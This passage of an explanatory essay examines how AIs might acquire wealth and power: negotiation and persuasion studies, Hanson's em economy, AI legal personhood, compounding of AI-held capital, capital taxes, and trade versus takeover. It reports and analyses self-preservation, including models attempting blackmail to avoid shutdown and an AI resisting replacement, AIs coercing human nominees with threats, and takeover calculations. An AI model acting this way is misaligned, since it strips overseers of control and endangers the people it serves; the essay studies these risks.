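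Simulated negotiations also tend to favour stronger models. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired models from different companies in supply-chain bargaining and measured how they split the surplus, the total gain from a deal. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept 33.6 per cent of the surplus against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 21.0 per cent against Google's Gemini-3-Pro. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the seller kept about 62 per cent.

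But models don't always exploit an advantage. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some negotiators a good fallback option or plenty of time and gave others neither. The models mostly ignored this leverage and conceded more when strong than when weak. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), sellers who knew what buyers valued made concessions without getting enough in return, so their knowledge helped the buyers more than themselves. A firm that profits from bargaining would have a strong reason to train these habits out of its models. *LLM Rationalis?* also tested models from the GPT-4.1 generation, which are far behind those of late 2026.

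Other experiments tested whether AI can change people's minds. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions with a human or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human in 64.4 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, while tailoring arguments to individuals added comparatively little. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Getting someone to sell their home is much harder than shifting their opinion on a policy, but the firm could also spend far longer than a single conversation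 persuading them.

### Hiring an AI adviser

Suppose the town hires an AI adviser that is as capable as the firm's negotiators and entirely loyal to the residents. It could explain the main risks, find the clauses that matter and warn residents when the firm was manipulating them. The residents still wouldn't understand the whole contract, but patients don't fully understand their operations either, and they can consent because they have good reason to trust a surgeon who does.

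The residents would need similar grounds for trusting their adviser. Surgeons have track records, and patients can get a second opinion or sue. A town that permanently sells all its land cannot learn from the result. People in Project Deal could not reliably tell when the agent acting for them was the weaker one. Residents could test several advisers on old contracts whose outcomes they already know, and choose advisers from competing companies, although models with similar training might make the same mistakes. They could also lease the land for ten years instead of selling it, which would let them judge the advice by its results, provided the soil was still good and someone still knew how to farm.

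In English law, independent advice can rebut a presumption of undue influence, but the adviser has to know enough about the transaction. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), an elderly woman who could not read gave her nephew almost everything she owned. The lawyer who independently advised her did not know this, and the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, set the gift aside. An AI adviser that could not see the firm's agreements with other AIs might also not know what the town's contract was worth.

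Even perfect advice would not give a destitute town an acceptable alternative. The adviser might find a rival bidder or persuade neighbouring towns to bargain together, and either could raise the price considerably. If neither worked, the residents would understand their position better but would still have to sell. They would need something from outside the bargain, such as a guaranteed income or a right to water that nobody could buy from them. The water right would protect them by preventing any sale of the water, including one on good terms.

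## Economies run by brain emulations or AIs, and how AIs could come to own wealth

The AI firm that bought the farming town promised its residents $320 million a year. AIs could make offers on that scale only if they had wealth of their own or controlled someone else's. How much they could get depends on what their work earns and who is entitled to the earnings. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes in unusual detail an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

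### Hanson's emulation economy

An emulation, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, that they can run faster or slower than a human, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks.

The economy changes because workers become easy to copy. An employer can train one brain emulation, or "em", for a job and then make a million copies, each with the same skills and memories. Employers can choose whom to copy, so most ems are copies of the few hundred most productive people. Many ems are "spurs", which do a few hours' work and then end or retire.

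Copying also drives down wages. Suppose an em lawyer earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who runs another copy gains $49 an hour, so copies multiply until the fee approaches the cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Talent earns little extra, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Humans can't compete at these wages, so they all have to retire.

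An economy today can build machines much faster than it can raise workers, but factories in an economy of brain emulations (ems) could make both. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long factories now take to duplicate their own mass. Caplan replies in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that political, economic and technological bottlenecks will keep the world economy from ever doubling in even a year. Hanson answers that similar obstacles delayed farming and industry but did not prevent them.

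An em that earns little more than its running costs pays most of its wages to the owners of its hardware and power supply. At first those owners are human, so humans as a group get rich quickly even though their share of the world's wealth falls. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson adds that ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. But people who owned nothing except their ability to work would have no income, so he advises everyone to get assets or insurance before ems arrive.

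### How long the human retirees would be safe

Younger people rarely kill or rob today's retirees. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that brain emulations (ems) would treat humans the same way, provided ems used the same legal and financial systems as humans and kept social ties with them.

Caplan objected that ems live too fast for this to be much comfort. *Caplan on Age of Em*, by Hanson, quotes him as saying that a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriation in each em generation becomes about 40 per cent in each human year, which implies roughly a hundred em generations a year. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so if a generation lasts 25 years, there would be only forty. The risk would still be alarming, at about 18 per cent in one year and 33 per cent in two.

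These calculations assume that the risk is the same in every generation and independent of what happened before. The risk could fall if respecting human property became a habit. Ems would also have a selfish reason to keep the habit, because their own minds would become inflexible after about a subjective century and they would have to retire too. A law that let working ems rob slow human retirees might later let younger ems rob them once they retired. Caplan instead expects the risk to rise as ems develop a separate identity and lose touch with humans who contribute only capital to the economy.

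Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into his forecast than he could offer. The em era might last only a year or two, and Hanson says he can't tell what would follow. For a healthy 40-year-old who retired on em investments, his forecast would therefore cover only about two of the next forty years.

### AIs that are not copies of people

Hanson expected ems to arrive before other AI had got even halfway to human abilities. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said he had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries off. This forecast now looks wrong, because AI agents already do substantial professional work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The em economy is still a useful thought experiment because it shows how copying workers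 would affect an economy even if they all had human values.

The points about copying and speed readily apply to other AIs. A company can load a trained model onto new chips almost at once, so the number of AI workers can grow as fast as the supply of hardware. The point about low wages probably applies too, but it depends on what else is scarce. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett explains that each extra worker adds less to output if other resources don't keep pace. For example, the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. Wages would fall less if railways, factories and power stations could multiply as fast as chips, or if governments limited copying.

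Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to work out who would receive the income:

output = F(*K*, G(*H*, *AI*))

*K* is physical capital, including computers and robots, *H* is human cognitive work, and *G* combines human and AI thinking into one input. Production needs both machines and thinking. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, it can replace human workers, and the supply of machines becomes the limit on production because software is easy to copy. Machine owners' share of income then rises towards 100 per cent. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that human wages would probably collapse but expect most people to be vastly better off, because they could live on investments and other income.

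Human jobs might last longer than in Hanson's em scenario if AIs are very unlike humans. Hanson thinks such AIs could more plausibly leave many jobs that people still do best than ems would. Ems are close substitutes for people, so an em that is better at one job is probably better at nearly all of them.

AIs are much less likely than brain emulations (ems) to inherit human values and loyalties. An em would remember a childhood and might have living parents. According to *How to Count AIs*, an AI agent's goals emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and no human fully controls the mix. In experiments, some models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. AIs also need not grow old as ems do, so they might not share ems' interest in protecting people who live on savings.

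Caplan draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks humans would stay in charge of AIs that were psychologically robot-like, whereas human-like ems might turn on humans in an ugly group conflict. But by "robot-like" he means docile, and an AI without a human psychology can still have its own goals. Employers also may not want docile workers. Hanson points out in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

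Caplan and Hanson's disagreement about how docile ems would be also explains why they disagree about ownership. Caplan assumes that ems would be slaves who owned nothing, so humans would keep all the wealth. Hanson thinks slavery is possible but would bring owners little profit once wages were very low, and he expects humans' share of the wealth to fall slowly.

### What the law allows in 2026

Present law is close to Caplan's assumption. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law treated AI systems as objects, which have neither rights nor duties, wherever it had addressed their legal status. An AI therefore cannot own a house, sign a contract in its own name or inherit.

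Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's law was the first, and mostly reflected opposition to rights for animals and the environment. Tennessee's bill, which excludes AI from the definition of a "natural person", passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that in September a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability.

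These laws change little for now, since AIs had no rights to lose, but they prevent state judges from recognising an AI as a person later. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the state bills and laws because none of them expires or requires legislators to review the science again. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court. Many legislators support such laws to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software.

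A legislature that wanted AIs to own property could give them the legal status of a corporation or of a human being. The law creates corporations as fictional persons and can dissolve them, but it recognises humans as natural persons and cannot simply withdraw their basic rights. Alexander and colleagues think that object status suits today's AI systems but tentatively favour natural personhood for some future systems with human-like abilities. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. The choice matters because natural personhood would be hard to reverse after AIs had grown rich. If an AI instead held its wealth through a corporation with human shareholders, dissolving the corporation would give the assets to the shareholders.

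### Companies, trusts and willing humans

An AI could control wealth without being a legal person if it can run a company, which already is one. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be natural persons, but those directors could approve whatever an AI recommended. Laws that ban AI personhood do not settle whether AIs may run a corporation, as AI Frontiers points out, though some newer bills would bar them from corporate office.

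*How to Count AIs* proposes a form of company, the "A-corp", with human owners and AI managers. The owner gives a manager AI a digital certificate, and no contract or payment binds the company without it. The manager can grant narrower permissions to other AIs. A manager that gave permissions to AIs with different goals might lose the company's money, so careless A-corps would tend to go bankrupt. The surviving ones would pursue coherent goals, which would make them easier to deter with fines. But those goals would generally be the managers', which might differ from the owners'.

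Trusts also separate control of property from its benefit. A trustee holds the property and must use it as the trust's founder directed. An AI can be neither a trustee nor a beneficiary while the law classes it as an object, but that may not matter much. American states let people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, even though the pet can't own anything. Places that allow trusts for a purpose might similarly allow one to keep an AI system running, and the founder could tell the trustee to follow the system's investment advice.

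An AI could also ask a human nominee to hold a bank account or a plot of land and follow its instructions. This arrangement is fragile because the nominee legally owns the property and could keep it for themselves, and the AI could not sue. The AI would have to keep the nominee loyal with regular payments, persuasion or threats.

Bequests might bring in much larger sums. Alexander and colleagues expect some people will want to leave money to companion robots. People can't leave money to an object, but they could leave it to a company or trust that the robot's software controlled.

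Bequests could also protect older generations. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes that they use enforceable contracts to pay younger generations for staying loyal to their elders' values. An AI that inherited on those terms would gain wealth by promising to stay loyal to the dead person's values.

The most obvious way for AIs to acquire wealth is to work for pay. Under present law, an AI's pay belongs to its owner, but it may be unclear who owns an agent that another agent created without instructions. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses Cowen's suggestion that nobody does. The article concludes that ordinary property law can assign these agents an owner, and that leaving their income untaxed would encourage unowned AIs to spread. An unowned agent could not legally own its earnings, but it might be able to control them by holding the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

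### Workers who earn only their running costs

Even AIs with full property rights might stay poor. If anyone can copy an AI worker cheaply, competition pushes its pay down to what it costs to run, so it spends all its pay on renting chips. AIs would struggle to negotiate higher pay, because people could create so many different AIs that some would accept the lower wage. Humans start with all the wealth and would collect the rent, so on this argument they would keep owning nearly everything.

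The humans receiving the profits would mostly be rich. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for the ownership of public shares in the United States, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. In their model, it makes no difference to a country's people whether foreigners or autonomous AIs take the profits.

Wages might also stay above running costs for a while. The first capable AIs would enter an economy with plenty of capital and few workers like them, and rules that made copying expensive could keep them scarce. Even Hanson's "near subsistence" wages leave some room for saving, since an em that earned twice its running costs could invest up to half its pay. In an economy that grew as fast as the one Hanson describes, modest early savings might grow into a fortune. Governments could tax machine income heavily, but AIs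 that worked together in one organisation could disguise pay and consumption as business investment.

AIs could also come to control wealth they never earned. Suppose a billionaire sets up a foundation, has an AI run it according to her wishes and then dies. The AI may go on pursuing what it thinks she wanted, and may resist being replaced because she never asked for that. Something similar could happen while she was alive if her values changed and the AI kept serving her earlier ones. Some people might even give an AI money and let it choose its own goals, as parents do with grown children. Low wages for AIs would not prevent any of this, because the money would come from human owners.

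The objection also assumes that the owners of wealth decide how to use it. AI Frontiers accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth or political power without any legal status. A company might make $100 million a year, pay $40 million to its human shareholders and let its AI manager invest the rest. The shareholders would own everything, but the manager would decide what the company builds, whom it funds and which other companies it buys. Hoel and Aguirre recommend, among other things, control by natural persons and readable decisions, which would help if those people understood enough to refuse some of the AI's proposals. The shareholders could also dismiss the manager, but if every competent replacement were another AI with similar training, the next one might make much the same decisions.

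## How faster growth turns into most of the world's wealth

AIs that own a small part of the world's wealth could end up with most of it without taking anything from humans. They would only have to save more than people do, or earn more on what they save.

### Ordinary compounding

Suppose humans own wealth *H* and AIs own wealth *A*. Humans consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, while AIs reinvest everything and earn a return that is higher by *g*. Then

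d ln(*H*/*A*)/d*t* = −(*g* + *c*)

The natural logarithm of the ratio of human to AI wealth falls each year by the gap in returns plus the fraction of their wealth that humans consume. If humans start with 95 per cent of wealth and AIs with 5 per cent, the ratio is 19 and its logarithm is about 2.94. Their wealth is equal when the logarithm reaches zero. With equal returns and humans consuming 3 per cent of their wealth a year, that takes 2.94 ÷ 0.03, or about 98 years. If AIs also earn 20 percentage points more, it takes 2.94 ÷ 0.23, or about 13 years.

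| Extra return AIs earn | Years until AIs own half | Years until humans own 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 251 |
| 5 points | 37 | 94 |
| 20 points | 13 | 33 |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. If AIs earned returns 20 percentage points a year higher than humans did, starting with 0.5 per cent of the world's wealth instead of 5 per cent would delay their catching up with humans by only about ten years.

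Humans could get richer the whole time. If their investments return 5 per cent a year and they consume 3 per cent of their wealth, that wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and is about seven times as large after 98 years.

Faster growth brings parity sooner if humans earn a fixed proportion less than AIs on their investments, because the gap between their returns widens. Suppose humans always earn nine-tenths of the return that AIs earn. Raising the AIs' return from 5 per cent a year to 100 per cent widens the gap from half a percentage point to ten points and cuts the time to parity from 84 years to 23. If humans and AIs earned the same return, parity would take 98 years at either rate.

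### Growth that speeds up

In this calculation, a fortune of any size earns the same rate. Tom Davidson of Forethought considers an economy that grows faster as it gets bigger. As in Hanson's em economy, machines do all the work, so a country can turn output into labour, which produces more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

A simple formula for this kind of growth is

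*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*kY*₀). Real economies would run short of energy or materials first, so the formula can only describe the approach.

In one example, two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40 neither trade nor share technology, and *k* is set so that the larger bloc's output goes to infinity at year 20.

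| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

The smaller bloc is always ten years behind, which matters little while the larger bloc grows at 5 per cent a year but a great deal once the larger bloc's output doubles in months. Over the same period, the smaller bloc almost triples its own output, and no one takes anything from it.

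Davidson estimates output would have to double every couple of years for one country to reach an overwhelming share. He thinks doubling in weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Economies that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. According to Davidson, a country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

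He thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would take the American share to roughly 70 per cent. Britain's rise is weak evidence about peaceful growth because it was also conquering an empire at the time. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

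Even a bloc that large would not make everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, already knows. Davidson replies that a dominant bloc could withstand the loss of trade. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of world output. It could also threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead, or reduce its dependence gradually. A short setback would matter little if its output were doubling every year or faster.

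Davidson is much less sure about copying. Countries that are behind can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a graph of how it improved with more computing time made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign buyers can also take a robot apart to copy its design.

If America led in AI, its companies would also compete to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German plant might use these systems to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own citizens richer. Davidson expects that only in special cases, such as when a small group has seized power or countries have allied against authoritarian states. He also considers whether members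 of a winning bloc would fear the precedent this would set.

But copying might be too slow to help. If technology advanced a hundred times faster than it does now, engineers who took a year to copy a robot would end up behind by as much progress as now takes a century. Engineers with AIs nearly as good as the leader's could copy it much sooner. The leader's chances therefore depend heavily on how far behind everyone else's AI is.

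### Resources that nobody owns yet

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured much of the rest could dwarf every economy on the planet. But access to this energy would not necessarily change countries' shares of world output, because a country that already had 60 per cent might claim only 60 per cent of the new resources.

It would gain more if arriving first brought lasting advantages. A podcast episode by Forethought lists several possible ones, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn by trial and error, and materials that nobody has to launch from Earth. Davidson leaves open whether these advantages would be large enough for the winner to take nearly everything.

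Claiming resources in space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. Eventually it runs out of things to invent, and other countries' technology catches up. If it has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, the others will still have only a tenth.

Claiming an empty asteroid looks peaceful because it takes nothing from an existing owner, though the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating territory in space. A claim on most of the sun's energy would be worth little unless the claimant could keep latecomers out. If the claimant used or threatened force to do that, and could not have become dominant otherwise, this would be conquest.

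### When the competitor is a population of AIs

Unlike a country, which has a border and a government, a population of AIs would work inside every country at once, alongside humans and often for them. As long as they all traded, humans and AIs would belong to the same fast-growing economy, so size alone would not give AIs an advantage. Each group's share of the wealth would depend on how much it saved and the returns it earned, as in ordinary compounding.

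That could change if AIs stopped trading with humans. In Davidson's argument, growth speeds up because output can buy more AI and robot labour, which produces more output. Humans who lost access to AI workers would lose this feedback loop. They might hold 95 per cent of the world's wealth and produce more than half of its output, yet still grow more slowly than AIs with 5 per cent of the wealth, provided the AIs had enough mines, factories and power stations to keep going alone.

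Humans also could not catch up just by copying technology such as robots, because they cannot speed up or copy themselves. They would need to own enough AIs that followed their instructions, which would put them in roughly the position of Germany with its own supply of AI engineers.

AIs might also coordinate more or less easily than a country does. A government that wants its economy to outgrow the rest of the world has to restrain firms that profit from exports. Copies of one model might restrain themselves without being told, but thousands of different systems might compete for human customers as firms do.

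Davidson comes closest to this case when he asks whether one company could outgrow the world. In his scenario, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machines can double in number every month, it will have $512 trillion by then. Davidson at first thought this unlikely because he expected doubling to take about a year just after AI reached human level. He later found it more plausible because the company's AI would already be well beyond that level. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, since so much industry could also produce weapons.

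### Who owns the capital when machines do all the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply similar reasoning to inequality among humans. They return to Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute wealth or some disaster destroys it. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital is less useful without more workers to use it. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

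Full automation would remove this correction, because robots could use all the hammers. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 per cent, as in Growiec and colleagues' model. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also stop catching up, since investors would no longer need their workers.

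But people save at different rates. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start richest, save most, can commit to keep saving, and take the amount of risk that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. Fortunes have rarely lasted, because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that someone who always wants more capital will save more and, in the long run, own most of the wealth.

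This describes some AIs better than it does any human family. An AI with an open-ended goal might always want more capital, and it doesn't have to die or leave its money to careless children. Yet Trammell and Patel mostly write as though the owners will be human, and they assume that property rights hold. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects to both assumptions. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it even if everyone respects human property.

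How fast this happened would depend on whether humans could get the same returns as AIs. Kulveit, commenting under Trammell and Patel's essay, thinks humans could not, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital that AIs would understand better than people do, so people could not buy a share of everything. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good AI investment advice. They worry more about small savers, who cannot buy into private companies. In the interview with Patel, Trammell added that, leaving out tiny companies, well under 20 per cent of the value of American companies is private. An ordinary index fund would therefore capture most of the growth, unless the fastest-growing firms stayed private or belonged to AIs that had no reason to sell shares.

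### Would capital's share really reach 100 per cent?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent. He argues that it can reach 100 per cent only if machines replace workers perfectly in every task or capital accumulates for ever. People keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Fast progress makes endless accumulation harder because new models make last year's chips obsolete. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, each new investment has to return at least 33 per cent a year, however much capital already exists.

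Obsolescence is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because it happens when investors can buy something better or cheaper. The owner of an old chip loses money, but a dollar spent on a new chip buys more computing. Albrecht allows that robots might make investment more efficient in this way, but says he does not know which effect would be stronger.

His argument also offers little protection against AIs. Suppose capital's share stops at 70 per cent because humans will not save for a return below 3 per cent. AIs content with 1 per cent would keep buying capital, and returns would fall until humans began to consume theirs. The mathematician Frank Ramsey reasoned in 1928 that the most patient people would end up owning all the capital. By that reasoning, the AIs would end up owning everything except humans' wages.

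Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel that wages might hold up because people value having a human involved. In one of his experiments, people would pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. They offered far less for the human print if 500 copies existed. Trammell was sceptical, arguing that a medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that once transport, yogurt and tents became cheap, people would spend all their money on singers, but people found new things to buy.

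Patel pointed out that only humans prefer to be served by humans. They would pay one another for coffee and therapy but also buy machine-made goods, while the machine economy would buy nothing from them. Human service jobs could therefore spread money among people, but the money people spent on AI products would come back only if AIs also wanted something from humans.

### Taxing wealth that grows by itself

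Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive and global tax on capital. It would have to be global because owners can move new investment abroad. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries needs about ten years to have twice as much in the one with lower taxes if the return is 5 per cent, but only a year if it is 100 per cent. A country that attracted most of the world's capital with low taxes might then outgrow everyone who wanted to punish it.

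Economists raised other difficulties with the tax. Albrecht argues that savers would respond by saving less, which would leave workers with fewer machines and lower wages. Lower wages matter during a transition in which people still live on them, but matter less once people earn almost nothing from work. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), Tyler Cowen quotes Tom Holden's argument that taxing capital slows growth permanently when capital is almost the only input. Cowen suggests taxing well-located homes and the luxuries of the rich instead. Zvi replies that such taxes fall on humans and not on AIs, so they would make humans' share shrink faster.

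Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. A heavy tax today leaves less to grow and be taxed later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future.

A simple compounding calculation gives a rough idea of the tax rate needed to protect humans' share of wealth. Suppose governments tax AI wealth each year and give the proceeds to humans, who consume 3 per cent of their wealth annually. The human share then settles at the tax rate divided by the sum of the AIs' extra annual return and the human consumption rate. If AIs earn 20 percentage points a year more than humans, a 5 per cent tax holds the human share at about 22 per cent, and an 11.5 per cent tax holds it at half. If returns are equal, a 1.5 per cent tax is enough to hold it at half. Governments would have to keep collecting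 the tax indefinitely, from taxpayers who might own most of the economy.

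## When trading with the weak pays more than taking from them

AIs that pay taxes and own most of the economy might also be strong enough to take the rest of it. Barnett, who expects AIs to trade rather than revolt, argues that they would probably earn less by taking it than by trading.

In Barnett's argument, an AI that wants resources can either try to take over the world or get very rich within a system of trade and law. A takeover would mean war, which uses up resources that could have produced something else, and the AI might lose. If it is so strong that it can't lose, humans are no danger to it, so it gains little safety by defeating them. Even an AI that could conquer the world may therefore do better by compromising. Barnett doesn't think this rules out a takeover, and he has put the chance of a catastrophic one in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

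### The arithmetic of a takeover

Suppose an AI cares only about how much of the world's wealth it gets, and ends up with nothing if it attacks and loses. Taking then pays only if

*p* × *s* > *t*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* is the fraction of the world's wealth that would survive the war, and *t* is the share it expects from lawful trade.

| The AI's position | Lawful share (*t*) | Chance of winning (*p*) | Wealth that survives (*s*) | Expected share from war (*p* × *s*) |
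|---|---|---|---|---|
| On course to own nearly everything | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| On course to own nearly everything, with overwhelming weapons | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.89% |
| Barred from owning anything | 0% | 10% | 50% | 5% |

An AI on course to own 99 per cent of the world's wealth can gain at most one percentage point by attacking, and it risks everything else. Even if it were certain to win, a war that destroyed more than 1 per cent of that wealth would leave it poorer. An AI that can't own anything should attack even at terrible odds, because it has nothing to lose. This is one reason Barnett wants AIs to have legal rights, and Salib and Goldstein use similar reasoning in their proposal. But overwhelming weapons can make an attack worthwhile even for an AI that already has 99 per cent.

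The formula also assumes that the AI values every unit of wealth equally. If it values each additional unit less, it needs better odds of winning before it attacks. Suppose it expects a quarter of the world's wealth from trade and a war would destroy nothing. An AI that values every unit equally would attack if its chance of winning were above 25 per cent, while one that values wealth by its square root would need a chance above 50 per cent.

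### What a bargain would leave to humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies a standard model of war to AIs and humans. Both sides can gain from peace because war destroys part of what they are fighting over, but neither will accept less than it expects to get by fighting.

Suppose the AIs have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's wealth. If they fight, they can expect 72 per cent of today's wealth and humans 8 per cent. A peace deal could leave humans with between 8 and 28 per cent. If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only a thousandth of the wealth, humans could not bargain for more than a thousandth.

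That might be plenty in an economy thousands of times larger than today's, but it would be far too little at the start. Eight billion people living at the population density of Bangladesh would fill about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third. Humans would need their largest share just when AIs were trying to build their first power stations and factories.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models do not apply when one side is far stronger, as when people step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. Even between rough equals, he thinks war is fairly likely, since AIs and humans would struggle to measure each other's strength and trust each other's promises.

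### Why an AI might attack anyway

Critics of Barnett reply that an AI would lose very little by fighting a war on Earth, compared with the long-run prize. A war that set it back 50 years would use up only a twenty-millionth of a billion-year future. This brings *s* close to 1 but does not change *p*. An AI that can lawfully have 99 per cent of the long-run prize would still need a better than 99 per cent chance of winning for war to be the better choice.

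A long future can favour war for another reason. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) models two equally strong sides. If they settle today, both must keep paying for weapons to protect their shares tomorrow, whereas if they fight, the winner never has to arm again. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. If both care about tomorrow as much as today, they prefer war whenever it would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. If they give tomorrow only a tenth of the weight, that threshold falls to about 4 per cent.

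This motive weakens if the AI needs little defence against humans. But humans who can't fight an AI might still build another AI that can. The first AI would then have a reason to restrain them, though it could do so by controlling chip factories and data centres, which would probably take fewer resources than killing everyone. Barnett's argument seems stronger against extermination than against this kind of control.

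An AI might also be unable to wait for its lawful share. Even if AIs as a group were on course to own 99 per cent of the world's wealth, one system might expect its developer to replace it in six months. Its own lawful share would then be close to zero, so even a 1 per cent chance of victory might look attractive. A larger group of AIs might fear that humans will soon learn to build systems that share human goals, and attack before their advantage disappears.

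Barnett again doubts that misaligned AIs would act as one side. But he accepts that a sudden shift in power is a problem, and wants institutions flexible enough to offer AIs something better than revolt. For example, a developer could promise to set aside money for a retired system's goals. That would raise *t* above zero if the system believed the promise.

A takeover doesn't need a decisive war either. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Erich Grunewald notes that violence also harmed early modern humans, and that Neanderthals had every reason to fight back. Neanderthals still went extinct, which he attributes largely to what modern humans did. The losses expected from a world war don't deter anyone from making a long series of small seizures, each of which may bring only small losses.

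### Comparative advantage

People who expect AIs to trade with humans often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
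|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, so each country has the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted.

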